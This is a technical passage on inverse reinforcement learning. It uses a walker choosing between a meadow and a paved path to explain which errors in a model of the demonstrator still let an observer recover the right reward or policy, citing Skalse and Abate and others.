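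The shaped reward for the meadow is such a rival. A walker who doesn't discount behaves the same way under it as under the original. But a planner who gives the second step half weight values the meadow at −0.5 under the original reward and at $5 - 6/2 = 2$ under the shaped one, so the planner's best path changes. An observer who wants to help people act on their more patient judgement therefore cannot learn that judgement from their impatient behaviour alone.

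### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that, in the soft-optimal model, assuming the wrong temperature for the demonstrator still gives the right ranking of policies, because it only multiplies the reward by a positive number. No other error in that model is guaranteed to preserve this ranking, and if the demonstrator is assumed to be perfectly optimal, no error is.

An observer who needs only the best policy can be less strict. In the action-based model that Ziebart and colleagues criticised, an action's probability depends on the best total still available after it. This model gives the right best policy for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The forgetful walker doesn't meet this condition, because the walker takes the worse path on most days. If the walker forgot the meadow on only one day in ten, the observer would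 infer +0.65, which has the right sign. The sign stays right as long as the walker forgets on fewer than about 32% of days.

Soft-optimal agents can break the rule too. Suppose one route has a total of 0, and two others share their first stretch and have totals of −0.5 each. The entropy bonus for having two options is 0.69, so a soft-optimal agent takes the shared stretch 55% of the time, although the single route is best. An observer using the action-based model would pick the wrong route, so two models are not interchangeable just because both describe noisy but sensible behaviour.

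Skalse and Abate show that for any continuous model, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward at nearly the maximum distance from the truth. This result is less serious than it looks because their proof uses rewards very close to zero. For example, when the meadow's total is 0.01, a shift of half a percentage point in the walker's habits reverses the inferred preference, but taking the wrong path loses only 0.01. They suggest excluding such tiny rewards.

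For larger rewards, the harm depends on how much the data reveal about the preference in question. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models of people caused large errors in the recovered reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Suppose a walker absent-mindedly takes the meadow on one day in a hundred, whatever its reward, and the observer has data from unlimited walks but doesn't know about the lapses.

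| True sum | Inferred sum | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.96 | 0.04 |
| −5 | −4.08 | 0.92 |
| −7 | −4.51 | 2.49 |

The same small lapse is negligible for the undecided walker but serious for the decisive one, who otherwise hardly ever crosses the meadow. In the original setting, the observer picks the right path in all three cases. But if roadworks lower the paved path's total reward by 5, the observer expects the third walker to cross the meadow on 62% of walks, while the true figure is about 13%.
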